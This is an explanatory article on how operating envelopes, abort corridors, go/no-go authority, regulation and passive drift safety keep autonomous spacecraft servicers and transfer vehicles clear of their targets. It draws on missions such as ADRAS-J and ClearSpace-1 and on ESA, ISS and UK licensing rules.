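# Operating limits and sandboxed testing for autonomous spacecraft, orbital robots and transfer vehicles

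## What is an operating envelope in orbit, and why is it harder to keep than a fence on Earth?

A servicer is a spacecraft that approaches another object in orbit, called the target, to inspect, repair, refuel, move or remove it. The target may be a working satellite, a space station or a piece of debris. Suppose a servicer is 300 m from a dead satellite and out of range of every ground station. Its computer measures where the satellite is, chooses the next burn (a short firing of the thrusters) and carries it out, and nobody on Earth learns of the burn until the next radio pass. Engineers therefore define the servicer's operating envelope beforehand, which is the set of positions, speeds, attitudes (the directions in which the vehicle points), forces and resource levels within which it may act.

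Real missions already work much like this. In 2024 ADRAS-J, a servicer from the Japanese company Astroscale, approached a spent rocket stage about 11 m long and weighing about 3 tonnes. Astroscale (2024) reports that ADRAS-J flew around the stage at a distance of about 50 m, with onboard software steering from laser range measurements. Observers on the ground could not have steered the spacecraft by watching it. Lidtke, Lindsay and colleagues report in *Telescope Observation Campaign of ADRAS-J Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* that fixed wide-view telescopes could no longer tell the two objects apart in mid-April, as the gap shrank from about 23 km to 2 km. Steerable telescopes did better, but in May the public orbit catalogue mixed up the two objects.

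Radio contact also has gaps, because a craft in low orbit passes over any one ground station for only minutes at a time. Comellini, Casu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety in GNC systems design for In-Orbit Servicing during close proximity operations* that a servicer that couldn't abort an approach by itself would need continuous ground station coverage, which could be expensive and constraining. Minduli Wijayatunga, an aerospace engineer interviewed for Universe Today's *An Artificial CORTEX to Guide Satellite Rescue Missions*, gives a failed thruster as an example of an event that calls for a decision on board.

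### The vehicles and their control loop

Servicers already do commercial work. Fakti.bg's *A New Industry Is Emerging in Space* reports that a Northrop Grumman craft docked with the satellite Intelsat 10-02 in 2021 to extend the satellite's life by about nine years. It also covers the Italian company D-Orbit, which operates transfer vehicles, spacecraft that carry satellites or payloads from one orbit to another.

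Some servicers carry robot arms, and so does the International Space Station. Gohd (2026) reports in *Robotic arm snags cargo spacecraft high above Earth* that two astronauts steered the station's Canadarm2 when it caught a Cygnus cargo craft around the start of December 2026. A free-flying robot is not attached to a larger structure and moves under its own thrust. The term covers both small machines like NASA's Astrobee, which uses fans to move about inside the station, and servicers that control their own bodies while their arms reach for a target.

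All these autonomous vehicles depend on a repeating loop of navigation, guidance and control. Navigation estimates where the vehicle is and how the target is moving by combining sensor readings with what engineers knew in advance. Guidance picks the path and attitude to follow. Control compares the estimate with the plan and works out which thruster should fire, and for how long. In the design that Comellini and colleagues describe, a supervising program sits above the loop and switches modes when a phase of the mission ends or a part fails. Some builders split their software along the same lines. GeekWire reports that Starfish Space, a company in Seattle, equipped its Otter servicer with a navigation system named Cetacean and a separate guidance program named Cephalopod. An error early in the loop spreads through the rest of it. If the navigation estimate is off by 20 m, guidance will plan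 a path that is safe from the estimated position but may be unsafe from the actual one.

### Orbit has almost nowhere to hover

A drone's geofence is a boundary in latitude, longitude and height that stays where the operator drew it. Satellite navigation gives the drone its position, and near the boundary the autopilot can make a multi-rotor aircraft hover, fly home or land. Once it has landed, no further decision is necessary.

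A servicer's boundary surrounds its target, which at 600 km altitude travels at about 7.6 km/s and circles the Earth every 97 minutes. The servicer moves at nearly the same speed, so only the small difference between their motions matters. A lower orbit is shorter and faster, so a vehicle below the target pulls ahead of it, while one above falls behind. A vehicle that fires its engine to speed up therefore ends up falling behind, because the burn raises its orbit.

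The Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill equations put numbers on this for a target in a circular orbit. Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, use them to model a servicer near a tumbling target. Let x be the servicer's height above the target, y its distance ahead, and n the angle in radians that the target sweeps each second. With the engines off:

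x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′

y″ = −2nx′

(One dash means speed, and two mean acceleration.) A servicer in a slightly lower circular orbit keeps a constant height, so x″ is zero and its speed along the track is y′ = −(3/2)nx. Over one orbit, which lasts 2π/n seconds, it moves −3πx. A servicer 100 m below its target (x = −100 m) therefore gains about 940 m on it every orbit, or close to 10 m a minute.

The second equation shows that y′ + 2nx stays constant while the engines are off. A stray forward push of size v sets that constant to v. The servicer then rises and sinks around an average height of 2v/n, and its average velocity along the track is −3v, three times the push and in the opposite direction. At 600 km, a push of 1 cm/s produces about 175 m of drift per orbit. If a servicer parked 100 m behind its target receives the same push backward, it drifts forward and passes about 37 m beneath the target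 about 51 minutes later.

A servicer can hold its position without thrust only directly ahead of or behind the target on the same orbit, and even there small errors make it drift. To stay 100 m directly below the target at an altitude of 600 km, it must thrust continuously, which uses about 2 m/s of velocity change per orbit. The danger is less obvious to one side, where a servicer that isn't thrusting swings back and forth through the target's orbital plane. If left at rest exactly 100 m to the side, it would reach the target 24 minutes later.

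These figures leave out air drag, which is the main disturbance in low orbits, and the pressure of sunlight, which matters more in high ones. Both push unevenly on two vehicles of different size and weight. The equations also assume a known starting position and speed. Reesman and Rogers (2018), in *Getting in Your Space*, stress that operators almost never know the relative position, velocity and orientation of two spacecraft exactly. They distinguish cooperative targets, which exchange data about their position and health with the approaching craft, from non-cooperative ones, which supply none. A servicer approaching a dead satellite has to measure both where the fence is and how far away it is, using cameras that direct sunlight can blind.

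### What the limits cover

A drone's geofence mostly limits position. An orbital envelope limits more variables, and the table lists the usual ones. Meinert and colleagues set the numbers for a simulated capture, and the propellant and time entries follow Comellini and colleagues.

| Dimension | Example of a limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Within 5° of the axis of a cone-shaped approach path | Solar panels and antennas outside the path |
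| Closing speed | Lower as the distance shrinks | Room to brake |
| Attitude | Grasping point within 5° of the servicer's line of sight | Cameras must keep it in view |
| Turning rate | At most 0.2 radians (about 11°) per second on each axis | Loss of control near the target |
| Arm motion and force | At most 2 newton-metres of torque at each joint, with caps on joint angle and speed | Damage to the arm or the servicer's own body |
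| Propellant | A check of the remaining supply before the next phase | Burns still to come, including an escape |
| Time | Final approach and capture only during ground contact | Operators can watch the riskiest minutes |

Engineers cannot set these limits one at a time. Position and closing speed depend on each other, because a vehicle that is still moving towards the boundary when it reaches it will cross it. A craft that can shed 1 cm/s of speed each second needs 50 m to stop from 1 m/s, and 12.5 m from half that speed. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) therefore sets the permitted speed according to the distance left and the strongest braking available. To slow down, the servicer fires its thrusters towards the target, and the exhaust can damage or dirty a working satellite's surfaces, so the servicer has to make its last braking burn while still some way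 from the target.

Attitude interacts with all of this, because turning to line up a thruster may point the camera away from the target. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) addresses the problem of satisfying several pointing limits at once, which traditional control methods handle poorly. Sunlight also restricts position. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) includes a cone, defined by the Sun's direction, that an inspecting craft must stay out of.

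When a servicer moves its arm, its body moves in reaction because it isn't bolted down like a factory robot. The space the vehicle occupies also changes, so the safe distance has to allow for every position the arm and panels can take.

A problem in one dimension of the operating envelope can use up the margin in another, as happened to Katalyst Space Technologies' Link servicer in 2026. Link was on its way to raise the orbit of NASA's Swift telescope when it went into an uncontrolled spin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rescue satellite gets close to NASA's doomed telescope* (2026), controllers stabilised it, but the recovery burned so much fuel that too little remained to lift Swift. Link later came within nine miles of the telescope and had to turn away.

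### Hardware, software and procedure

Some limits are physical. A thruster built to produce 7 newtons of thrust cannot produce 70, whatever the computer commands, and a mechanical stop keeps a joint from bending too far. These limits are dependable but coarse, because thrust strong enough to carry a servicer out of danger can also drive it into the target.

Onboard software can apply finer limits that change with the situation. On ADRAS-J, a monitoring program checks for anomalies in the spacecraft and in its distance from the target. If it detects one when the target is closer than a set threshold, it orders an abort, a burn that ends the approach and moves the servicer away. An unexpected attitude anomaly triggered an abort a third of the way through a flight around the rocket stage at a distance of 50 m. Another abort occurred on a later approach, when the craft was holding position about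 15 m from the stage, Astroscale reports. Other programs, called safety filters, correct dangerous commands before they reach the thrusters.

Procedural limits depend on people. For Orbital Express, a 2007 demonstration by the US military research agency DARPA, planners marked steps at which the spacecraft would stop and wait for "authority to proceed". Reesman and Rogers explain that ground operators chose which of these stops to enforce. A procedure lets people judge situations no programmer foresaw, but it needs a working radio link. The spacecraft also needs somewhere to wait, and waiting in orbit usually requires thruster burns.

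### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Engineers test software before they trust it with any of this, and they use "sandbox" for two different arrangements. In the stricter sense, a sandbox lets people observe the software as it runs, but removes or limits its power to affect the real vehicle. For instance, a new controller might run on the flight computer with no connection to the thrusters.

In the looser sense, a sandbox is a place to rehearse. At its technical centre in the Netherlands, the European Space Agency (ESA) has a robot arm on a 33 m rail that carries a camera towards a scale-model satellite in a darkened room, with a lamp in place of the Sun. ESA's *Satellite ready for close-up* (2025) describes how the Lithuanian company Blackswan Space used the rig to test AI-based navigation. Rehearsal produces evidence about how software will behave later, while confinement, the stricter sense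 of the word, limits the harm the software can do now, even if that evidence is wrong. From here on, "sandbox" means confinement unless it is described as rehearsal.

### What counts as misbehaviour

Misbehaviour is conduct that the operator did not intend or authorise. The ADRAS-J aborts cut the manoeuvres short, but they were not misbehaviour because the software worked as its designers intended. An unplanned burn towards the target would count as misbehaviour, whatever the cause.

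The cause may be a fault, meaning that a part or program does not work as designed. In 2005, incorrect navigation data made NASA's DART spacecraft burn too much propellant. It ran out and hit the satellite it was supposed to manoeuvre around. Safeguards can also have faults. Starfish Space's Otter 24C launched on October 1, 2026, to inspect dead objects for NASA, and the company declared it lost on November 3. Wall (2026) reports in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* that an error in the fault protection had switched off the radio and prevented the craft from restoring contact.

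A spacecraft can do the wrong thing even when every part works, if its goal is badly set. For example, engineers might score a path planner on propellant saved but forget to penalise exhaust that strikes the target. A planner that brakes late and close to the target would then meet the goal it was given.

Learned errors come from training. A program trained on examples or simulated trials can respond well in almost every case and badly in a few, without any faulty line of code. The learned controller in *From Orbit Matching to Docking* (2026) completed its simulated rendezvous in 994 of 1,000 test runs. The simulation left out sensor noise and thruster errors, so the runs don't show how well the controller would perform with either.

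Unlike all of these, an attack is meant to cause harm. An intruder could forge a command, feed false measurements to the navigation software or tamper with an update, and time the interference to do the most damage. Failure rates from ordinary testing are little help in estimating this risk.

The remedy depends on the cause and may be a repair, a better goal, more training or stronger security. In flight, though, all of these causes may first appear as a vehicle pointing or moving in a way nobody planned. When Astroscale announced the abort at 15 m, it reported an unexpected relative attitude and a safe retreat but was still investigating the cause.

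## Where are the boundaries drawn, and who may let a vehicle cross them?

Every spacecraft that visits the International Space Station crosses two boundaries on its way in. The outer one, the approach ellipsoid, is a stretched ball centred on the station. According to NASA's *Crew Dragon Exits Station’s Approach Ellipsoid* (2020), it is 4 km long, 2 km wide and 2 km deep, so it extends 2 km ahead of and behind the station, and 1 km above, below and to either side. The inner boundary, the keep-out sphere, has a radius of 200 m.

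Published accounts often confuse radius and width. The Planetary Society, in *International Space Station approach zones*, describes the sphere as 200 m wide, which would put its edge 100 m from the centre of a station about 109 m long. A visitor could then come within 50 m of the station's ends without permission. Reesman and Rogers make the opposite error. Their text doubles every dimension of the ellipsoid, making it reach 4 km ahead of the station and 4 km behind and giving it eight times the volume, although the caption of their diagram agrees with NASA.

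A craft may enter the sphere only with approval and along an approach corridor, a path with limits on position, speed and attitude. Reesman and Rogers mention exceptions, such as flights that survey the station. On final approach, a craft must generally stay at least 2 m from any structure. If the station's robot arm will catch it, the craft must bring its docking mechanism into a spherical volume of roughly 30 cm and hold it there for up to two minutes. A craft that has to escape must reach a path on which it can coast safely for 24 hours, and leave the ellipsoid within 90 minutes.

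### Why the station has an ellipsoid

The ellipsoid dates from the mid-1990s, when the European and Japanese space agencies proposed to build their own cargo craft for the station. Lane (2015), in *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come*, explains that the concept left these partners free to design their own approaches and gave everyone clear boundaries for judging safety margins. Corridors mark out the space that engineers have analysed. Visitors may not fly unanalysed paths, so nobody has to prove that every possible path near the station is safe.

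The ellipsoid's size is a compromise. A larger ellipsoid has more safety margin but takes up more space. With a very small one, a minor change in the analysis could create a safety problem. Lane also lists two practical constraints: the range of the radio link between the craft and the station, and the distances at which a craft switches navigation sensors.

The boundary also determines who is in charge. In 1994 the station programme decided that visiting vehicles could operate from their own control centres, which later included Toulouse, Tsukuba and Hawthorne in California. Each centre has its own flight director, but only one flight director can have the final say when a vehicle is a few hundred metres from a crew. "At some point the command structure must be unified," Lane writes, and joint operations begin at the ellipsoid. To check the visitor's figures, a NASA controller independently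 calculates the craft's rendezvous burns, except for the Russian Soyuz and Progress.

Astronauts can also stop an approach. Spaceflight Now's *Dragon rendezvous profile* describes the plan for an early flight of SpaceX's Dragon capsule. The crew would test their hold and abort commands when Dragon was 250 m beneath the station, just outside the sphere. Dragon would then stop again at 30 m and at 10 m. Testing the commands early makes sense because the crew should know they work before an emergency.

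The number of permissions a craft needs can change even if its boundaries stay the same. On Orbital Express, planners divided the "authority to proceed" stops into minor and major ones, and operators could enforce both kinds, only the major ones, or neither. Reesman and Rogers describe seven levels of autonomy built from these choices. At level 0, operators on the ground approved every action. At level 6, the spacecraft ran several sequences in a row without stopping, potentially with no ground contact.

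A sphere is easy to describe but fits orbital motion poorly. An article in War on the Rocks argues against spherical keep-out zones as a general rule between satellites. A satellite above or below its neighbour naturally drifts away from it, so a large zone in those directions adds little protection. A satellite that waits for a hostile visitor to enter the sphere may have no time to move, but a sphere big enough to give warning would make much of an orbit unusable. These objections are weaker at the station, because visitors cooperate and announce their plans, and because the ellipsoid is longest along the orbit, the direction in which vehicles drift fastest.

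### An approach under ESA's guidelines

The station's rules protect a crew. For uncrewed missions, Comellini and colleagues equate safety mainly with not creating debris, and they think design rules inherited from crewed flights are probably too restrictive. ESA says the cost of meeting crewed rendezvous standards often inhibits commercial missions. It therefore led a group of manufacturers, operators, insurers and national agencies in writing its Guidelines on Safe Close Proximity Operations for uncrewed missions.

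ESA published Issue 2 of the guidelines on 5 October 2021. ESA (2023) announced an Issue 3 in a presentation, and the update came out in 2024. ESA supplies the full text on request. The zone sizes and corridor rules below come from Comellini and colleagues' summary of Issue 2. Some of the more precise definitions come from a study that ESA started in January 2023 because its working group had found gaps in how to verify the guidelines. *Close-Proximity Operations Design, Analysis, and Validation for Non-Cooperative Targets* (Vasconcelos, Gaggi and colleagues, 2025) applies those definitions to a real mission.

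While a servicer is still far from a dead satellite, it navigates by its own absolute position, and ground controllers usually lead. The first boundary it meets is the approach zone, which is centred on the target's centre of mass and usually measures several kilometres. To enter, the servicer needs a reliable onboard estimate of its position relative to the target, which it must then keep up to date. Inside the zone, it may follow any path that stays outside the keep-out zone. Mission designers can choose paths on which a servicer that stopped responding would drift clear, or they can rely on active protection.

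The keep-out zone is the volume in which a collision could occur. Issue 2 gives its usual size as around a hundred metres, though every mission sets its own. The servicer may enter only through the approach corridor, which is generally a cone with its tip at the target. The corridor also limits the closing speed, relative attitude and relative rotation rate, so a servicer in the right place can still break these limits by turning too fast. Once inside the zone, the servicer must control its position and attitude together, because a tumbling target can swing a solar panel into a servicer that only holds its distance.

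#### Cancel and Abort

Inside the keep-out zone, a wider abort corridor surrounds the approach corridor. A servicer that strays out of the approach corridor but stays within the abort corridor can no longer succeed on that attempt, though it is not yet in danger. It performs a Cancel, retreating to a safe state, usually an earlier holding point, from which it can try again. If it leaves the abort corridor, safety is in doubt and it performs an Abort, which must put it on a path that stays clear of the target without further thrust. Comellini and colleagues note that an Abort may also reconfigure the servicer in a way that prevents it from resuming the mission.

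ESA limits the acceptable probability of a collision. Engineers use simulations beforehand to choose limits for an abort corridor within which no collision is imminent. During the approach, the servicer's onboard computer only has to compare a few estimates with those limits, which is easier than continuously calculating the probability of a collision. Outside the keep-out zone there are no corridors, so someone must calculate the risk at set points in the mission, such as after each burn.

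This shortcut is only as good as the navigation estimate, so Comellini and colleagues list other conditions that can trigger a Cancel or an escape burn:

- The servicer loses track of the target for longer than a set time, or its position estimate becomes too uncertain.
- Two sensors disagree and the software cannot resolve the conflict.
- A thruster or reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns the craft) reaches its limit.
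- The planned path would cross into a zone before the servicer has clearance to enter it.

These checks catch many navigation errors, but a sensor error that is steady, plausible and shared by every sensor could still get past them.

#### Go or no-go

Each phase ends at a decision point, where either ground control or the servicer checks a list of conditions before the approach continues. The decision point is an event in the mission's timeline and has no fixed location, although planners may have to ensure that it occurs outside a certain zone.

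The guidelines allow either the ground or the onboard computer to give the go-ahead. In the approach zone, either the ground or the servicer may trigger an Abort, but in the keep-out zone the servicer must be able to trigger one without any outside command. At a closing speed of 5 cm/s, the servicer would cover the last 5 m in 100 seconds, which leaves controllers little time to notice a fault, agree on what it means and send a command. The servicer must still be able to abort after any single failure in its subsystems.

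The last decision point comes just before capture. Engineers draw a clearance envelope around each craft that allows for all its moving parts. Until the go-ahead for capture, the two envelopes may touch but not overlap. Once they overlap, the servicer soon reaches the point of no return, where finishing the capture is safer than firing the thrusters to leave. The servicer can abort only before that point, so the capture decision has to rest on evidence gathered by then.

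### How ClearSpace-1 set its limits

ClearSpace-1 is an ESA-funded mission to capture an object that has no fittings for capture and bring it out of orbit. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed for an earlier target, VESPA, an adapter from a 2013 launch of Europe's Vega rocket. *ClearSpace-1 In-Orbit Demonstration Mission* (Steimle, Marie and colleagues, 2025) describes the current plan to capture PROBA-1, a 95 kg ESA satellite that still works after more than 20 years. Operators will switch off its attitude control before the capture so that it behaves like debris, but they can switch it back on to steady the satellite if an attempt fails. The plan assumes a launch at the end of 2028.

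For the VESPA version, the engineers made the keep-out zone a sphere with a radius 1.5 times the sum of the servicer's and target's largest radii. If a servicer reached 4 m from its centre with its arms out and its target reached 1 m, the radius would be 7.5 m, far smaller than the roughly 100 m typical of Issue 2. The difference shows how freely a mission may size its own zones. A small sphere gives the servicer more room to inspect the target before the strictest rules apply, but less distance in which to correct a mistake.

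Vasconcelos and colleagues assign the three decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who gives the go-ahead | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the approach zone | Ground controllers | Critical systems work; flight checks have confirmed the relative position estimate and the short burns |
| Enter the keep-out zone | Ground controllers | The target has passed inspection; the arms are out and working; the servicer can track position and attitude while it manoeuvres |
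| Capture the target | The servicer's computer | Tracking and control are reliable; the servicer is inside the approach corridor |

Before ground controllers let the servicer into the keep-out zone, it must hold its position just outside while they compare its pointing error, position error and tracking success with set thresholds. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that this test is useful even though the servicer has already flown there under continuous control, because it was estimating only its position on the way in. Inside the zone it must also track the target's attitude, perhaps with different control settings, so good performance on the approach is weak evidence that it will perform well there.

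The boundary between Cancel and Abort shifts as the servicer gets closer. Along most of the approach corridor, a small violation leads to a Cancel. Very near the point of no return, the engineers consider a gentle retreat unsafe, so any departure from the corridor triggers an Abort.

#### Silence means retreat

In the PROBA-1 plan, the servicer starts using relative navigation about 30 km from its target and spirals in to a range of at least 100 m. It then flies around PROBA-1 at decreasing distances to test its sensors. For about three weeks it rehearses the capture, moving from a holding point to about 10 m from the satellite and back. During each rehearsal, the angle of sunlight must stay within limits and the Earth must not appear behind the target in the camera's view. The close-range cameras cannot work in the Earth's shadow, so a rehearsal normally ends when the two craft enter it,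 with a short burn away from the target.

Controllers load two timelines for each rehearsal. The active one contains only a return to the holding point, and the disabled one continues the approach. When the servicer reaches 10 m and has a good fix on PROBA-1, controllers can send a command that enables the approach. If the command doesn't arrive, the servicer goes back. Steimle and colleagues use the same default for the capture. Controllers therefore don't need a working radio link to prevent an approach or a capture.

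After that command, ground controllers can still intervene until the point of no return, but Steimle and colleagues do not count this as added safety, because the onboard fault protection is already responsible for intervening. Human authority over ClearSpace-1 is thus greatest at a distance of about 10 m, when controllers still have time to look at the data.

An emergency avoidance burn and the new approach that follows would use about 10% of the mission's total velocity change, so the plan allows the servicer to retreat instead. After an avoidance burn, the servicer enters a safe mode with its thrusters off. The rendezvous computer regains control only after the fault is resolved and ground controllers decide to resume.

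Until capture begins, the mission must also keep the probability of unintentional contact at or below 1 in 10,000. ESA (2025) uses the same threshold in its handbook on complying with debris rules. Besides crashes, its definition of unintentional contact can include a touch during docking that falls outside the planned surfaces or speeds, and damage from thruster exhaust. Engineers have to include equipment failures and combinations of failures in the calculation, and repeat it whenever the system departs from its expected condition, such as when a sensor fails during the approach.

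### Transfer vehicles far from any target

A transfer vehicle may complete its mission without deliberately approaching another object. Engineers then have no target to draw a zone around, so the limits apply to the vehicle's burns, the satellites it releases and its remaining propellant.

Before a burn, the operator predicts the vehicle's path after it and compares that path with the predicted paths of tracked objects. This is called screening. If the new path passes too close to something, the operator changes the timing or size of the burn and screens it again. ISO's *Identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions between orbiting objects* (2026) is an international standard dedicated to the subject.

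Screening works only if operators know each other's plans, since an active satellite may move as well. ESA expects operators to share predicted paths and planned manoeuvres in standard formats, name a contact for other operators, and decide in advance when they will act if the other operator doesn't answer. An operator whose spacecraft cannot manoeuvre has to say so, so that others can assume it will coast. ClearSpace-1's planners want an agreement with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, in case one of its satellites comes near during the rendezvous.

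SpaceX describes two layers of protection for space stations. Planners first design the satellites' paths to stay far from the stations, which requires predicting close approaches several weeks ahead with limited accuracy. An automatic system then plans manoeuvres to avoid any remaining close approaches.

A clear result covers only the burn that the operator screened. If a transfer vehicle at 600 km is meant to speed up by 50 m/s but overshoots by 1%, the error is 0.5 m/s. The vehicle then drifts at three times that speed, or 1.5 m/s, and is almost 9 km from its predicted position after one orbit. An operator can guard against this by screening a range of possible outcomes and having the onboard computer cut off the engine if the burn runs longer than planned. The vehicle's position needs to be measured again before the next burn.

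A satellite can collide with the transfer vehicle that releases it. If the vehicle pushes the satellite out exactly sideways, their orbits cross and the satellite comes back to the vehicle half an orbit later, whereas a push along the direction of travel makes them drift apart. For servicers, Comellini and colleagues state the general requirement that the release must separate the two craft fast enough that any drift is harmless until one of them can manoeuvre to avoid a collision. A released satellite can also endanger other spacecraft. Reesman and Rogers report that the space station's operators plan the release of small satellites months ahead and coordinate with the Global Precipitation Measurement satellite, which flies in a similar orbit.

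The propellant limit reserves enough propellant to dispose of the vehicle at the end of its mission. ClearSpace-1, holding PROBA-1, will lower the bottom of its orbit to 350 km, where air drag should bring both down within five years. For a transfer vehicle in a circular orbit at 600 km, the same change takes about 70 m/s. If the vehicle weighs 300 kg and its exhaust leaves at 2.2 km/s, it must reserve roughly 9 kg of propellant that it may not use for deliveries. If a 100 kg satellite fails to separate, the reserve must rise to about 12 kg because the vehicle has to move the extra weight. An operator who respects this limit will cancel a delivery rather than use propellant reserved for disposal.

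### Which limits carry legal force?

Most of the rules described so far bind only those who agree to them. A company that signs a contract to visit the space station must meet the station's specifications, and ESA can impose its requirements on missions it funds. Elsewhere, industry practice has developed through voluntary bodies. The best known is CONFERS, the Consortium for Execution of Rendezvous and Servicing Operations, which DARPA set up so companies could work out common practices with the US government.

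CONFERS's work fed into the international standard ISO 24330, *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations (RPO) and On Orbit Servicing (OOS)* (2022), which sets what it calls "the broadest boundaries for behaviour" and leaves the details to later standards. Its principles cover how organisations run their programmes, so a mission still needs its own approach corridor. ESA's guidelines are much more specific, and any country may use them. Both documents are voluntary but become binding when a contract or licence refers to them. ESA reports that its guidelines are being added to the European space standards (ECSS). ESA's *Close-Proximity Operations Workshop* (2024) discussed including the main ones in the agency's own debris standards, which are due for revision in 2026 and 2030.

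Licences exist because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for authorising and continually supervising what their companies do in space. How they do this varies. Reesman and Rogers found in 2018 that no national or international policy explicitly regulated proximity operations. In the United States, companies sought approval from one agency after another. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio use, approved the docking of Orbital ATK's first Mission Extension Vehicle with the satellite Intelsat 901. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was dealing with the vehicle's cameras, because US law requires a licence to photograph the Earth from orbit. None of these permissions was designed to review an approach corridor.

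France addressed on-orbit servicing in an update to its space operations law, which Vasconcelos and colleagues list alongside the ISO and ESA documents, so its rules have a legal force that guidelines lack. In Japan, the space agency JAXA's safety standard for servicing missions defines a keep-out zone as a region that the servicer must not enter unintentionally. The zone can be any shape that contains the target and allows for errors in the expected path and attitude. The standard covers debris from collisions and damage to debris-prevention equipment, but not the loss of either craft's mission, which is a commercial matter. It is separate from the licence a Japanese company needs from its government.

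#### The UK licence

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Space Operations licence applicants and licensees* (2026) states that anyone who conducts proximity operations from the UK needs a space operations licence under the Space Industry Act 2018. Applicants answer more than 140 technical questions and submit a cyber security strategy. They should allow at least six months, or twelve if the mission is new or complex. The regulator has issued separate guidance for proximity operations.

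Under British law, operators propose their own zones, corridors and abort rules; the law does not prescribe a 200 m sphere. Applicants must show that their risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", and the Civil Aviation Authority judges each mission individually. It can take enforcement action against a licensed operator that departs from the plans in its application, so limits that an engineer chose during design can become legally enforceable.

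The guidance also gives a legal answer to who may let a vehicle cross a boundary. A UK operator must have access at all times to the technical means of controlling its spacecraft, and must have final authority, which only the government or the regulator can override. This test identifies the organisation accountable for the spacecraft, and it does not appear to require a person to choose each burn. An operator can therefore leave the capture decision to an onboard computer and still be accountable for it.

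Transfer vehicles are more complicated because several operators may share one flight. The regulator tells applicants who plan to use another company's orbital manoeuvring vehicle that they may need to work with that company on their application. It is harder still to decide who is operating a satellite while another company's servicer is holding it.

#### A sandbox for rules

That question came up in a UK "regulatory sandbox", a trial scheme in which regulators and companies try out rules together on simulated cases. Despite its name, the scheme ran no flight software and did not confine a spacecraft's computer, so passing through it is no evidence that a controller is safe.

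Three companies, Astroscale, ClearSpace and D-Orbit, ran the first stage for the government between December 2024 and March 2025. The RPO Operators Consortium's *Regulatory Sandbox for Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2025) describes how they invented a mission with up to three servicing jobs and submitted a mock licence application based on some of the regulator's real questions. The regulator's responses showed where the rules were unclear. The companies recorded 61 problems, including a lack of guidance on missions whose later targets are unknown when the licence is granted, and on how far the regulator would involve itself in operational decisions.

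One proposal from the RPO Operators Consortium would extend the operating envelope to the licence. At present, an operator may not know how to get approval for a servicer that will visit several satellites, including some whose owners haven't signed up yet. Under "envelope-based licensing", the regulator would approve a range of targets and operations in advance, and the servicer could visit any satellite within that range. This could save much repeated paperwork, but it would also make the limits of the envelope the main safeguard, since the regulator might not examine each new target as closely. The consortium's members are companies that would benefit from easier licensing, and its report does not represent government policy.

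The UK government has continued to use sandboxes. In October 2025 the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) listed the proximity-operations sandbox among its priorities with the Civil Aviation Authority. By August 2026, according to UKspace (2026), the UK Space Agency had added two sandboxes for the 2026–27 financial year, one on re-entry and one on licensing several missions together, and was asking industry what to try next.

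## What keeps the vehicle clear if its engines or computer fail?

The limits described so far work only if the servicer can still act on them. A computer can restart in the middle of an approach, or a valve can stay shut when the next burn is due. Passive safety protects the target in these cases without any working software. Planners choose each leg of the approach so that, if the next burn never happens, the servicer stays clear of the target for a stated time as it drifts.

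The time a drifting vehicle must stay clear after a failure varies. *Chance-Constrained, Drift-Safe Guidance for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Berning, Burnett and Bieniawski, 2024) gives 24 hours as a common figure, while *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) uses a single orbit and a keep-out zone with a radius of 25 m. Operators have several radio passes in a day to revive the craft, but may have none in a single orbit.

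Passive safety requires more than being outside the keep-out zone. A servicer 300 m from its target and heading straight for it is still outside a 200 m zone. In *Safety in Forced Motion Guidance for Proximity Operations*, Borelli, Gaias and Colombo (2023) would call it "point-wise" safe at that instant. *Towards Robust Spacecraft Trajectory Optimization via Transformers* (2024) treats this weaker condition as passive safety with a drift time of zero, which provides no fault tolerance.

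### Two coasts after a missed burn

The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which describe drift within the orbital plane, also cover sideways motion and thrust. In full, they are:

x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′ + fₓ

y″ = −2nx′ + fᵧ

z″ = −n²z + f_z

As before, x is the servicer's height above the target, y its distance ahead, and n the target's angular speed (0.00108 radians per second at 600 km). The new terms are z, the servicer's distance from the target at right angles to the orbital plane, and fₓ, fᵧ and f_z, the accelerations from the thrusters. The equations hold only while the servicer is close to the target.

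With the thrusters off, they have an exact solution. Let x₀, y₀ and z₀ be the position when thrust stops, x₀′, y₀′ and z₀′ the speeds at that moment, and θ = nt, where t is the time since then in seconds:

x = (4 − 3cos θ)x₀ + (x₀′/n)sin θ + (2y₀′/n)(1 − cos θ)

y = y₀ + 6(sin θ − θ)x₀ − (2x₀′/n)(1 − cos θ) + (y₀′/n)(4sin θ − 3θ)

z = z₀cos θ + (z₀′/n)sin θ

Only y contains θ outside a sine or cosine, so after each orbit the servicer returns to the same height and the same distance to the side, but it has moved along the track by −12πx₀ − 6πy₀′/n.

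Suppose a servicer at an altitude of 600 km is waiting 1,000 m behind its target, and planners want to move it to 500 m behind. It can push itself towards the Earth and stop half an orbit later, or push itself backward, drop into a slightly faster orbit, and stop after one full orbit.

| | Downward push | Backward push |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each of the two burns | 13.5 cm/s | 2.9 cm/s |
| Time to reach 500 m | 48 minutes | 97 minutes |
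| If the stopping burn never happens | Loops back to 1,000 m behind | Hits the target 97 minutes later |
| If the stopping burn quits halfway | Loops between 500 m and 750 m behind | Hits the target after two more orbits |

The downward push requires almost five times as much velocity change, but planners often choose it because it uses natural motion to get some passive safety. Goggin and Spencer (2019), in *Rendezvous Mission Risk Reduction Through Passive Safety Analysis*, describe a common approach that starts with such a vertical push and ends with thrusters holding the vehicle on a straight line.

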